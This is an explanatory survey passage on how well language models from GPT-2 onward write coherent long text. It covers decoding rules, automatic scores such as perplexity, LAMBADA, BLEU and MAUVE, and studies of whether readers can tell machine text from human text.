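*Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?*, a 2019 paper by See, Pappu and colleagues, compared Fan and colleagues' system with the smallest GPT-2, the only version OpenAI had released when they ran their experiments. GPT-2 had 117 million parameters and the older system had 255 million, so a larger size could not explain any advantage GPT-2 showed. But GPT-2 had learned from 45 times as much text before See and colleagues trained it further on the same Reddit stories. Both models wrote 150-word stories with top-k sampling, at many values of k.

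GPT-2 made much better use of the premise than Fan and colleagues' older model. For each of 1,000 human stories, the researchers calculated the probability each model assigned to the story after its real premise and after nine others. The real premise gave the highest probability 80% of the time with GPT-2, compared with 40% with the older model and 10% by chance. Fan and colleagues had originally reported only 16% for their model, a difference they attributed to changes in their code, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

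GPT-2 was also somewhat better than the 2018 model at recognising the right order of sentences in a story. The test compared the first 15 sentences of a human story with 14 altered versions, each with two neighbouring sentences swapped. GPT-2 rated at least one altered version above the original in 2.2% of cases, and the 2018 model did so in 3.4%. Guessing would give an error rate of 93%, so the 2018 model was already good at this kind of local coherence.

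The two models repeated themselves almost equally when they used the same k. At k = 10, which Fan and colleagues had used, only 42% of the words in the older model's stories were distinct, compared with 60% in human stories. At k = 2, GPT-2 repeatedly wrote that its narrator had "always been a strong man". As k grew towards the full vocabulary, both models came close to the human level of repetition. See and colleagues concluded that decoding was the main cause of the repetition and that more training data alone would not remove it.

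Other researchers blamed training. *Straight to the Gradient* (2021) repeats an argument by Welleck and colleagues that sampling hides the underlying problem, since a well-trained model would not rate a loop as the most probable text. Their remedy, unlikelihood training, penalizes the model for giving a high probability to a token it should avoid, such as one that has already appeared. The two positions are compatible, because sampling is enough to stop the loops but does not change the probabilities that cause them.

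See and colleagues did not use human raters, and they measured variety better than quality. With k = 1,000, GPT-2's vocabulary was about as varied as a human writer's, but it made errors that the scores did not measure, such as "The plane sat idle at 3:26 PM on a Thursday night." The researchers thought the next advances would have to come from better reasoning, knowledge and planning.

### GPT-3 against earlier story systems

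By 2022 researchers had built systems that added outlines or commonsense databases to models of GPT-2's generation. *The Next Chapter* (Xie, Cohn and Lau, 2023) compared several of these systems with GPT-3. The older systems had extra training on the story collections, whereas GPT-3 was given only two or three example stories in its input. All of them used nucleus sampling with p = 0.95. Three online workers rated each story from 1 to 5, and university volunteers repeated the exercise with different stories.

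These are the average scores that online workers gave to stories written from Reddit premises. ProGen, which expands a story in three stages, was the best of the older systems on these premises.

| Writer | Fluency | Coherence | Logic | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 4.37 | 4.67 | 4.48 | 3.47 |
| ProGen | 3.45 | 3.08 | 2.57 | 1.98 |
| Human (first ten sentences) | 4.13 | 4.22 | 3.75 | 2.97 |

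GPT-3 led by 0.9 points on fluency, 1.6 on coherence and 1.9 on logic. The older systems could already write passable sentences, so the larger gains came in how the sentences fitted together. The volunteers' ratings showed the same pattern, so one careless group of raters is unlikely to have produced it.

The comparison with human writers is much weaker. Xie and colleagues cut the human stories off after ten sentences, often before any ending, and GPT-3's stories averaged only 121 words. Human news articles averaged about 500 words, but GPT-3 stopped at about 150 even when instructed to write more. Shorter texts are easier to read and offer fewer chances for error. When the researchers checked ten of GPT-3's news stories by hand, seven retold real events with names and other details intact, so the model did not have to invent a consistent set of facts for those.

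In their section on limitations, Brown and colleagues wrote that GPT-3's samples "start to lose coherence over sufficiently long passages", but they did not give the length at which this began. The samples sometimes repeated the same point in different words, contradicted themselves, or included sentences and whole paragraphs that did not follow from the text before. Brown and colleagues also saw a weakness in the training method, which gives every token equal weight regardless of its importance.

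### How far the causes can be separated

Decoding is the easiest of the three causes to isolate, because researchers can change the rule and leave the model as it is. Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, paid trained readers to mark errors in paragraphs of 80 to 145 tokens. With greedy decoding, GPT-3's paragraphs contained more errors than those of GPT-2, a model with less than a hundredth as many parameters, under ordinary sampling. The researchers then added a frequency penalty, which lowers a token's score each time the token appears:

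new score = score − (number of earlier uses × penalty)

With this one change, greedy decoding went from the worst setting tested to the best, and readers marked about as few errors in its output as in human paragraphs. A poor decoding rule could therefore cancel the benefit of a much larger model, at least within a paragraph.

Dou and colleagues also kept the decoding rule fixed and compared models. From the smallest GPT-2 to GPT-3, readers found fewer incoherent passages and fewer mistakes about facts and common sense, but grammar errors did not fall further between the full GPT-2 and GPT-3. Self-contradictions, however, were rarer in the smallest GPT-2 than in larger models, because its text was often too confused to contradict itself. Grover, which had the same design and size as the full GPT-2 but was trained on news, made fewer factual and common-sense errors than GPT-2 in news paragraphs.

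GPT-3 differs from GPT-2 in its data and context window as well as its size, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. Brown and colleagues also trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same mixture of text and with the same context window, so these models differed mainly in size. Readers generally found the larger models' short news articles harder to tell from human ones, which is good evidence that size improved passages of a few hundred words.

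Attention's contribution is harder to quantify because it depends on scale. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), an LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of predictive performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Because the benefit of attention grew as models improved, it can't be assigned a fixed share of the progress. Attention was also not the only possible route. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a modern recurrent design competes with transformers as both grow, and that its computation rises in proportion to the length of the text rather than the square of the length. But that design came years after GPT-2 and GPT-3, which were both transformers.

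None of these experiments varied attention, model size and decoding separately and had people read the resulting stories at a length of several pages. The evidence can separate the effects of these factors on next-word prediction and on short passages, but it doesn't show how much each contributed to GPT-2's coherence over a "page or more" of text.

### Instruction training and ChatGPT

GPT-2 and the original GPT-3 only continued text. A user who wanted an essay had to write something that an essay would follow, such as a title and an opening line. A plain request might produce an essay or a list of similar requests, since both occur on the web.

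In January 2022 OpenAI made models trained further to follow instructions the default in its service for developers, where it had been testing them for more than a year. People first wrote good responses to requests for the model to imitate. People then ranked several of the model's own responses, and training made the kind they preferred more likely. Brown and colleagues had already named learning from people as a promising direction. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chat page that used a model of this kind. Anyone could now ask for an essay with an introduction and a conclusion, read the draft and ask for changes. Getting a usable page depended much less on writing a clever opening for the model to continue or on trying repeatedly.

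Instruction training is therefore a fourth possible cause in any comparison between a model from 2019 and one from 2022 or later. Xie and colleagues describe their model, text-davinci-001, as the initial GPT-3 of June 2020, but OpenAI used the name text-davinci-001 for a version with some instruction training. Part of the model's lead over the older story systems may come from that training instead of its size.

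## How much of the improvement do automatic scores record?

Much of the evidence for progress since 2015 comes from automatic scores, which a program computes without a human reader. They are cheap and repeatable, and they measure gains in word prediction precisely. Most are far less informative about whether a whole article or story is coherent, because they average over single words or compare short runs of words.

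### Perplexity

Perplexity, the score for how well a model predicts a text, is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. For a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−[log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … ] / N)

Suppose a model reads "Marta lit the stove" and gives each word, when its turn comes, these probabilities:

| Word | Probability | −log(probability) |
|---|---|---|
| *Marta* | 0.05 | 3.00 |
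| *lit* | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| *the* | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| *stove* | 0.20 | 1.61 |

The last column adds up to 9.21, the average is 2.30, and e raised to 2.30 is 10. A score of 10 is what the model would get if each word were one of ten equally likely choices. A perfect predictor would score 1.

The average in this calculation is the loss that Kaplan and colleagues measured. Their formula implies a perplexity of about 10 for a model the size of GPT-2 and about 5 for one the size of GPT-3. Perplexities are comparable only if they use the same text and the same unit. At 1.4 tokens per word, for example, a perplexity of 10 per token is about 25 per word.

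Predicting text and writing it are also different skills. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) cites an experiment in which the pooled guesses of 50 people were right 28% of the time, against 36% for GPT-2, but that doesn't mean GPT-2 wrote better than those people.

### What the average hides

One strange word can greatly raise the perplexity of a four-word sentence. If the sentence were "Marta lit the lake", and the model gave *lake* a probability of 0.01%, the perplexity would rise from 10 to 67. In a 10,000-word story, the same substitution would raise it by less than 0.1%.

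Improvements shrink in the same way. Suppose that 1% of the tokens in a text depend on something far back, such as the drowning of Marta's husband. An old model with a perplexity of 18.0 gives each of these tokens a probability of 0.01. A new model gives them 0.5 and predicts everything else exactly as before. For a story, this would be an enormous advance, but the average loss falls by only

0.01 × log(0.5 / 0.01) = 0.039

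and the perplexity goes from 18.0 to 18.0 × e^−0.039, or about 17.3. A model that had learned nothing about distant text could get the same score by raising the probability of every token by 4%, for instance from 10% to 10.4%.

Sentence-level scores often contain information about coherence that is lost when scores are averaged over a passage. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025) measured the perplexity of a single sentence after two versions of a story, one that fitted the sentence and one that made it incoherent. Every model tested assigned the sentence a lower probability in the incoherent version. The comparison works because the researchers knew which sentence to check. Liu and colleagues, who scored whole passages, found no such clear signal.

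### LAMBADA, a test of the words that need context

*The LAMBADA dataset* (Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2016) contains passages from novels, each with its last word missing. People can guess the word if they read the whole passage, but not if they see only the final sentence. In one passage, the narrator sits under a tree with toast, fruit and cold, clean water. The final sentence is "It almost made up for the lack of coffee", with *coffee* removed.

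The passages came from unpublished novels, so that general knowledge of famous books would not help. The researchers filtered them in three steps:

1. They dropped a passage if any of four simple language models gave the missing word a probability of 0.175% or more.
2. One person read the whole passage and had to name the exact word. A second person then had to do the same.
3. Up to ten other people saw only the last sentence and had three guesses each. If anyone found the word, the researchers dropped the passage.

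Only about one in 25 of the passages shown to people survived. The final dataset has 10,022, with an average length of 75 tokens.

An LSTM got none of the test words right, but it got 21.9% right on unfiltered passages from the same novels, so it was a competent model by the standards of the time. On the test passages, choosing a random capitalised word from the passage was right 7.3% of the time, more often than any of the models, because many of the answers are names. The models scored near zero partly because the filter had removed passages that similar models found easy. Some differences between the models also did not show up in accuracy. For example, adding a cache of recent words to a counting model left its accuracy at 0.1% but cut its perplexity on the missing words from 3,125 to 768.

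LAMBADA passages are only about a paragraph long (75 tokens), although the benchmark is often described as a test of long-range context. That length is well within the range that Khandelwal and colleagues' LSTM could use. In more than 80% of the passages, the missing word has already appeared, so a model can gain a lot by learning which earlier word to copy. A good score is evidence that a model can use a paragraph to predict one word, but it is only weak evidence of how well the model handles a page and no evidence of how well it handles a novel.

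### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

Radford and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-2 on LAMBADA and on WikiText-103, a standard set of Wikipedia articles. They measured perplexity on all the words in WikiText-103 but only on the missing words in LAMBADA.

| Model | WikiText-103 perplexity | LAMBADA perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier results | 18.3 | 99.8 | 59.23% |
| GPT-2, 117 million parameters | 37.50 | 35.13 | 45.99% |
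| GPT-2, 345 million | 26.37 | 15.60 | 55.48% |
| GPT-2, 762 million | 22.05 | 10.87 | 60.12% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 17.48 | 8.63 | 63.24% |

The Wikipedia scores alone show only a small part of GPT-2's improvement. On Wikipedia, the full model beat the earlier record by less than one perplexity point, about as much as in the invented example above. On LAMBADA, it cut the record perplexity by a factor of more than eleven. Even the smallest GPT-2, which had twice the record perplexity on Wikipedia, easily beat the record on LAMBADA.

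Part of the contrast arises because the model that set the earlier Wikipedia record was trained on WikiText-103, whereas Radford and colleagues had removed Wikipedia from GPT-2's training text. The fairest comparison is therefore among the four sizes of GPT-2. From the smallest to the largest, perplexity fell by 53% on Wikipedia and by 75% on LAMBADA, so the gap remains but is much smaller.

The accuracy column, by contrast, understates the improvement. The earlier system that scored 59.23% could choose only words from the passage, while GPT-2 could choose any word except very common ones, which a filter excluded. Without the filter, GPT-2 scored 52.66%, and the best earlier language model had scored 19%, so the apparent gain of four points was closer to 34. Most of GPT-2's errors without the filter were words that could reasonably continue the sentence but not end it.

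GPT-2 fell short of the record on only one of the eight prediction datasets, the One Billion Word Benchmark, where its perplexity was 42.16 and the record was 21.8. The benchmark's sentences are shuffled, which removes all long-range structure. Radford and colleagues thought the shortfall was probably due to both this shuffling and the benchmark's large amount of training text.

LAMBADA scores continued to rise with GPT-3:

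| Model | Year | Accuracy | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 2016 | 0% | Any word allowed |
| Best language model before GPT-2 | 2018 | 19% | Any word allowed |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 52.7% | Any word allowed |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 63.2% | Very common words excluded |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 76.2% | No examples |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 86.4% | Several solved examples first |

The last two rows describe the same model. For the last, Brown and colleagues put solved fill-in-the-blank questions before the passage, which made it clear that the answer was a single word. The extra ten points came from this change to the prompt, but the same change lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20%. Perplexity on the missing words was 3.00 without examples and 1.92 with them, so by 2020 little room for improvement remained on this test.

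Many of the test passages may also have been in GPT-3's training text. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) cites an estimate of 57%, and suggests that this may explain part of GPT-3's lead over the paper's own model, T0. When Brown and colleagues scored GPT-3 only on the passages that showed no overlap, the result was within half a percent of the full score. This is more direct evidence, so memorisation probably explains little of the gain. But switching from the official dataset to the version used for GPT-3 raised T0's accuracy from 27.8% to 40.5%, so small differences between LAMBADA scores in different papers mean very little.

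Overlap was a more serious problem for ordinary perplexity. Brown and colleagues found that the four Wikipedia tests used for GPT-2 were almost entirely in GPT-3's training data, so they dropped those tests and relied on the Penn Treebank, which predates the modern internet. GPT-3's perplexity there was 20.5, down from GPT-2's 35.8.

None of this makes perplexity useless as a guide to how well a model uses context. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced DeepMind's Gopher models, gives both scores for six sizes:

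| Parameters | WikiText-103 perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 44 million | 41.54 | 30.1% |
| 117 million | 28.01 | 41.2% |
| 417 million | 19.48 | 51.9% |
| 1.4 billion | 14.29 | 62.1% |
| 7.1 billion | 10.81 | 68.5% |
| 280 billion | 8.12 | 74.5% |

In a family of six similar models, those with lower perplexity always scored better on LAMBADA, which tests how well a model uses the context of a paragraph. The same may not hold for the structure of a whole article.

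### Why BLEU fails for stories

Perplexity and LAMBADA test how well a model predicts human text. To score what a model writes, researchers long compared it with a human text for the same task. The best-known score of this kind is BLEU, which comes from machine translation. It computes the share of single words in the machine text that also occur in the human reference, and does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the machine text is too short.

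Suppose a story has just mentioned that the sun is coming up, and the human author continues, "Marta walked down to the lake at dawn." A model writes, "Marta walked down to the lake at noon." Seven of its eight words match, as do six of seven pairs, five of six triples and four of five runs of four:

BLEU = (7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5)^(1/4) = 0.5^(1/4) = 0.84

This score is very high for a sentence that contradicts the one before it. Another model writes, "She put on her coat and went outside." That sentence fits the story but shares no words with the reference, so it scores zero.

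In translation, the source text limits the range of good outputs, so overlap with a reference is some evidence of quality, but a story has countless good continuations. Adding more references helps a little, but no set could cover them all. *Text Generation*, a review of 257 papers by Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), reports that overlap scores are also poor at measuring how consecutive sentences depend on one another, and that they often agree poorly with human judgments. Yet BLEU, an overlap score, was the most widely used automatic measure in the review, appearing in 69 papers, compared with 23 for perplexity. It is popular largely because it is inexpensive and easy to use.

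### Comparing collections with MAUVE

A human story and a machine story can both be good without sharing a sentence, so comparing large collections of each makes more sense. *MAUVE* (2021) introduced a score of the same name that does this. A language model converts every passage into a list of numbers reflecting its wording and content, and a clustering program groups passages with similar numbers. The share of human passages that fall in each group gives a distribution P, and the share of machine passages gives Q.

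A model can go wrong in two ways. It may write things that people do not, such as endless loops, or it may never write some of the things that people do. To capture both, the program mixes the distributions and measures how far each lies from the mixture:

R = λP + (1 − λ)Q

distance of P from R = sum of P × log(P / R) over all groups

It calculates the distance of Q in the same way and repeats both calculations for many values of λ between 0 and 1. The pairs of distances, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, trace a curve, and MAUVE is the area under it. A value near 1 means the two collections have a very similar mix of passages.

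MAUVE avoids BLEU's main problem because it doesn't need a matching reference. But it scores a collection as a whole, so it can't show which story went wrong. Its score also depends on what the lists of numbers capture. For example, MAUVE would probably put Marta's story in the same group with or without the sentence about her husband's death.

### Scoring the order of sections

Deng, Kuleshov and Rush (2022), in *Model Criticism for Long-Form Text Generation*, scored an article's structure rather than its words. They reduced the article to one structural feature, such as the order of its sections, and estimated how likely that feature would be in human writing.

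They first learn from human articles how often each type of section follows every other type. A classifier then assigns a type to each section of a machine-written article. Finally, they calculate a perplexity over the types instead of the words, which they call latent perplexity.

In an invented example, 50% of human biographies open with "early life", 40% of "early life" sections are followed by "career", and 25% of "career" sections are followed by "personal life". An article in that order has a latent perplexity of (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25)^(−1/3), or 2.7. If the third section is instead a second "career" section, which follows the first in only 2% of human cases, the figure rises to 6.3, even if every sentence is flawless. The aim is to match the human value, because an article can also be too predictable.

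Deng and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data whose rules they knew. Each sequence passed through 50 hidden states, and each state produced a short string of letters. A transformer trained on these sequences reached a word-level perplexity of 2.28, close to the best possible value of 1.99. But the order of states in the sequences it generated had a latent perplexity of about 65, compared with 44 in the real data. The transformer predicted the next symbol very well without learning how the states followed one another.

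They then trained two small models, GPT-2 and the similar GPT-Neo, on medical papers from PubMed, scientific papers from arXiv and Wikipedia articles. They trained one version of each model with section titles and one without. Removing the titles hardly changed ordinary perplexity. For GPT-2 on the arXiv papers, it rose only from 13.94 to 14.13, while latent perplexity rose from 6.72 to 9.52, compared with 3.87 for human papers. GPT-Neo predicted the words of these papers better than GPT-2, with a perplexity of 12.73, but ordered its sections worse, with a latent perplexity of 9.01. A common mistake in the generated Wikipedia articles was repeating a type of section.

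The researchers tested whether a short context window caused this by repeating the experiment with Wikipedia articles whose sections were short enough for two to fit in the window. GPT-2 still did worse without titles (6.24) than with them (5.18), so the window was not the main reason.

For the PubMed papers, human annotators also judged whether the order of the sections made sense:

| Writer | Perplexity | MAUVE | Latent perplexity | Human rating |
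|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo without titles | 11.09 | 0.75 | 7.92 | 0.50 |
| GPT-Neo with titles | 10.96 | 0.85 | 4.17 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 without titles | 11.50 | 0.91 | 3.76 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 with titles | 11.38 | 0.90 | 2.68 | 0.88 |
| Human authors | – | 0.96 | 2.58 | 0.87 |

Perplexity favoured GPT-Neo, whose papers the annotators rated lowest. MAUVE came much closer to their ranking but did not reflect the large difference between the two versions of GPT-2. Latent perplexity ranked the four models exactly as the annotators did. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the annotators judged section order, the only thing latent perplexity measured here. They did not judge whether the papers were accurate or worth reading.

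Larger models did not solve the problem. Perplexity on Wikipedia without titles fell from 15.84 for the smallest GPT-2 to 11.99 for the largest, but latent perplexity stayed about the same, at 5.47 and 5.56. Deng and colleagues found something similar in how articles about films refer to people, for example whether a pronoun follows a name. The human pattern scored 6.26, the smallest GPT-2 7.22 and the largest 7.62.

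However, GPT-2's Wikipedia articles were almost indistinguishable from human ones in their mix of topics. On a measure of which subjects tend to occur together in one document, they scored 123.3, against 124.7 for the human articles. For comparison, a GPT-2 trained on medical papers scored 140.1. The small models had learned which topics belong in an article but not what order to put them in.

The largest model in these experiments had 1.5 billion parameters, and Deng and colleagues left open whether much larger models would do better. Their results show that perplexity can improve while structure does not, but they are not evidence about the structure of articles by GPT-3 or later models. Even a perfect latent perplexity would not rule out many other errors, since an article with its sections in the right order can still give its subject two different birth dates.

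### Narrative coherence scores in 2026

Ilinykh, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs Vision-Language Models*, applied several structural measures to newer systems. People and five models wrote stories for the same 60 sequences of film images. The models, released in 2024 and 2025, included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers scored each story on five properties:

- how strongly it concentrates on a few recurring people and things
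- how varied the links between neighbouring parts are, such as cause, contrast or sequence in time
- how often the topic changes from one part to the next
- how consistently its characters stay present
- how closely its mentions of characters match the images

They combined these into a narrative coherence score both as an ordinary average and as a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. Two values of 0.5 give 0.5 either way, but 0.9 and 0.1 have an average of 0.5 and a geometric mean of 0.3.

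*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reports the results for short and for more detailed instructions. Lappin also co-authored the original experiment.

| Writer | Average, short instructions | Average, detailed instructions | Geometric mean, short | Geometric mean, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
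| InternVL3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.17 |

Humans scored highest in every column. With short instructions, they also led on every individual property except how well the stories matched the images, where GPT-4o scored 0.58 and humans 0.45. The human stories used more causal links and went beyond what the pictures showed. But on the geometric mean with short instructions, the human lead over GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL was small enough to be due to chance.

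The human stories may have led partly because they were shorter. With short instructions, they averaged 76 words and the models' stories averaged 177. A longer story has more room to introduce new people and things, which lowers the first of the five scores. With detailed instructions, the human average rose to 165 words, and the human score for concentration on recurring people and things fell from 0.79 to 0.69. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.64 to 0.66, so the human lead over GPT-4o shrank from 0.15 to 0.03.

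A higher score may also not always be better. Ilinykh and colleagues count frequent changes of topic towards coherence, whereas *The Reader is the Metric* treats similarity between sections as a sign of it, so the same story could gain on one scale and lose on the other. *Not (yet) the whole story* (2024) avoids this by scoring a model's story and a human story for the same images on coherence, repetition and match with the pictures, then measuring how far the model's scores are from the human ones, whether higher or lower. This measures likeness to human writing, so a machine story that was better than the human one would be marked down for it.

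A further test measured the perplexity of the finished stories using three of the models that had written some of them. Measured with Qwen3-VL, the human stories averaged 13.58 with short instructions, while the averages for the machine writers ranged from 3.12 to 4.31. As in Holtzman and colleagues' comparison of decoding rules, a lower value means only that the text was more predictable to a machine, not that it was better.

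Lappin concludes that human narrative is less predictable and more cohesive than machine narrative, and suggests that it may reflect deeper understanding. The scores support the first claim well and the second less firmly. They do not measure understanding. They also do not count contradictions, a task researchers now usually give to model judges. Even with detailed instructions, the machine stories averaged only 203 words.

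## Can readers tell machine text from human text, and does a longer passage help them?

Automatic scores miss much of what a reader would notice, so researchers also show people a passage and ask whether a person or a machine wrote it. Detection accuracy is the share of passages that a judge labels correctly. When people wrote half the passages, a judge who guesses will be right 50% of the time on average.

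Most readers do little better than guessing when they try to tell text by GPT-3 or later models from human text. People who regularly use AI for their own writing do far better, and so do the strongest language models of 2026. A longer passage helps judges who know what to look for but has done little for other readers.

### From 16 tokens to 192

*Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019) showed raters progressively longer parts of the same passage. Raters first saw 16 tokens, about 11 words, and judged whether the passage was "definitely" or "possibly" human, or "definitely" or "possibly" machine. The visible text then roughly doubled at each step until they had seen all 192 tokens, about 140 words, and they could change their answer each time. Half of the 300 passages were web text of the kind GPT-2 had trained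 on. A GPT-2 with 774 million parameters wrote the other half, using top-k sampling for 50 passages, nucleus sampling for 50 and sampling from the full distribution for 50.

The researchers first recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small sums for short tasks. Even when shown the whole passage, these workers were right about half the time, and when they answered "definitely", they chose "human" more than 70% of the time. The researchers then switched to university students and went through ten examples with them as a group. The students labelled 71.4% of the full passages correctly, and their accuracy rose with passage length. When shown 16 tokens, they usually answered "possibly human". They needed more text to decide on "machine" than on "human", probably because they called a passage human until they found something wrong with it.

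The ten examples don't account for the whole 20-point gap, because the students also paid closer attention than the workers. Some questions told raters which answer to choose, to check that they were reading, and the students got 92% of these right while the workers got 83%. Accuracy also varied widely among the students, from 58% to 92% for those who judged at least ten full passages. Each rater reconsidered the same passage up to four times, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of seeing more text from the effect of judging it again.

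### Odd sentences and common words

Ippolito and colleagues also trained classifiers, programs that sort passages into human and machine, on about 400,000 examples for each decoding rule. They built them from BERT, a language model from Google. The table gives accuracy on full passages:

| Decoding rule | Students | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 40 | 64% | 88% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.96 | 77% | 81% |
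| Full distribution | 71% | 79% |

Text generated with top-k sampling was the hardest for people to detect, although it was the easiest for the classifier. Top-k sampling removes most of the senseless words that readers notice, but it also makes common words too common. When GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, the 500 most common tokens made up as much as 80% of its opening tokens under top-k. In human writing and under the other two sampling rules, it took at least 1,100 tokens to reach that share. A classifier can learn this difference from a large training set, but readers don't track word frequencies. People were better at noticing errors of meaning that leave word frequencies normal, such as a passage that called Atlanta the "information hub of the nation's capital".

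The classifier trained on top-k text also generalized poorly. It labelled 90% of new top-k passages correctly, but only 44% when the machine passages came from the full distribution, which is worse than guessing. It had learned features of one decoding rule rather than a general difference between human and machine text. A classifier's accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well a model writes, because changing k can alter the accuracy while the model stays the same.

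### How much text a detector needs

Many automatic detectors give each token a score, such as its probability according to a language model, and average the scores over the passage. As with perplexity, a few unusual words can shift the average a long way in a short passage, so human and machine averages overlap more than they do in a long one. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, derive the number of tokens, n, that such a detector needs:

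n = (1/ρ) × ((a × σ₀ + b × σ₁) / (μ₁ − μ₀))²

μ₀ and μ₁ are the average token scores for human and machine text, and σ₀ and σ₁ measure how widely those scores spread. The factor ρ is less than 1 when neighbouring tokens share some information. The values a and b depend on the error rates the user will accept. If the detector must wrongly flag no more than 1% of human passages and catch at least 80% of machine passages, a is 2.33 and b is 0.84.

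In one of Janga and Zhan's simulations, the averages differ by 0.25, both spreads are 1 and ρ is 0.54. The detector needs (3.17 / 0.25)² / 0.54, or about 298 tokens. Halving the difference to 0.125 quadruples the length to about 1,190 tokens. The required length grows rapidly as models approach human writing on whatever the detector measures, and no length is enough if the difference disappears.

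Janga and Zhan also tested three simple detectors on text from two small open models, allowing each detector to wrongly flag 5% of human passages. All three caught more machine passages as the passages grew longer. The best, Binoculars, caught 10.5% at 10 tokens and 59% at 200.

The same reasoning suggests why a longer passage may not help a person. A reader who sees nothing unusual in one machine-written sentence will probably see nothing unusual in the next twenty, unless they contain an error that can appear only in a longer text.

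### GPT-3's news articles

Brown and colleagues tested readers on the eight sizes of GPT-3. They gave each model the titles and subtitles of 25 real news articles and had it write an article of about 200 words for each. About 80 people in the United States judged each model's articles, mixed with the real ones. As a control, the researchers used a deliberately bad model, with 160 million parameters, no example articles in its input and more random output. Failure to spot its articles would have suggested that participants weren't paying attention.

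| Model | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|
| Control | 86% |
| 125 million parameters | 76% |
| 350 million | 61% |
| 760 million | 68% |
| 1.3 billion | 62% |
| 2.7 billion | 62% |
| 6.7 billion | 60% |
| 13 billion | 55% |
| 175 billion | 52% |

Accuracy clearly fell as the models got larger, though not at every step. The high score for the control shows that participants could recognise bad text. For the largest model, their accuracy was close to chance, and only 12% of answers were right for its article about a split in the United Methodist Church.

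Brown and colleagues knew of Ippolito and colleagues' finding that accuracy rises with length, so they repeated their test with 12 articles of about 500 words, more than twice the length of the earlier ones. Participants identified the control model's articles 88% of the time and the largest GPT-3's articles 52% of the time, the same as with the shorter GPT-3 articles. The two tests used different articles and different people, so a small effect of length could have gone unnoticed, but there was nothing like the students' improvement on GPT-2. News may also be hard to judge, because a short report has a familiar structure and a reader who doesn't know the event can't tell which details the model made up.

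### What untrained readers look for

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, extended the test to stories and recipes and asked readers for their reasons. For each type of text, they collected 50 human examples and generated 50 each with GPT-2 and GPT-3. They cut every text at the end of a sentence soon after 100 words. Each of 780 Mechanical Turk workers judged five texts, some by people and some by one of the two models.

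The workers were right 57.9% of the time when judging a mix of human and GPT-2 texts, and 49.9% when the machine texts came from GPT-3. Accuracy fell most for stories, from 62% to 48%. In the GPT-3 test, they answered "human" about two-thirds of the time, so they recognised about 64% of the human texts but only 36% of GPT-3's.

Clark and colleagues sorted the reasons readers gave in 150 of the GPT-3 responses. Nearly half concerned form, such as spelling, grammar or style, and only a quarter concerned meaning. GPT-3 rarely made mistakes of form, so form was a poor guide to whether it had written a passage. Readers also drew opposite conclusions from the same feature, taking grammatical errors as a sign of a machine in one case and of a person in another. One reader attributed a GPT-3 story to a human because its pirate wanted to be at home with his wife and son, which the reader thought a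 machine wouldn't understand.

The researchers then gave three kinds of training to 1,170 new workers, who judged the same GPT-3 texts:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Written advice on useful and misleading clues | 52% |
| Three practice texts with answers and explanations | 55% |
| Three practice pairs, each with a human and a machine text | 53% |

Only the practice texts made a statistically reliable difference, and only when the researchers pooled all three types of text. The training did change what readers looked at, doubling the share of comments about meaning to 50%. But it raised their confidence more than their accuracy, with "definitely" answers going from about 50% to about 65% while accuracy rose by five points.

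This is better evidence about training than the comparison of students and workers, because the trained and untrained groups came from the same website and read the same texts. It shows only that a few minutes of training do little. The students had gone through more examples, and GPT-2's text had more mistakes for them to find.

### Why accuracy near 50% cannot record further gains

Detection accuracy measures whether a particular group of readers can tell a particular set of machine texts from a particular set of human ones. When they can't, their accuracy is about 50%, and a better model can't lower it further. GPT-3 reached that point in 2020, although its developers reported that its longer samples contradicted themselves. The same readers would get the same score on a later model that never contradicted itself.

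For *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 people. Participants could not reliably tell human text from machine text, whichever of six language models had written it. The test therefore could not show whether some of the models wrote better than others.

Small differences near 50% are also very hard to measure. To have an 80% chance of telling a true accuracy of 52% from guessing, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

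((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5 / 0.02)² = 4,900 judgments

A study would need about 39,000 judgments of each model to show that readers detect one 52% of the time and the other 51%. Clark and colleagues had 650 for each combination of model and type of text.

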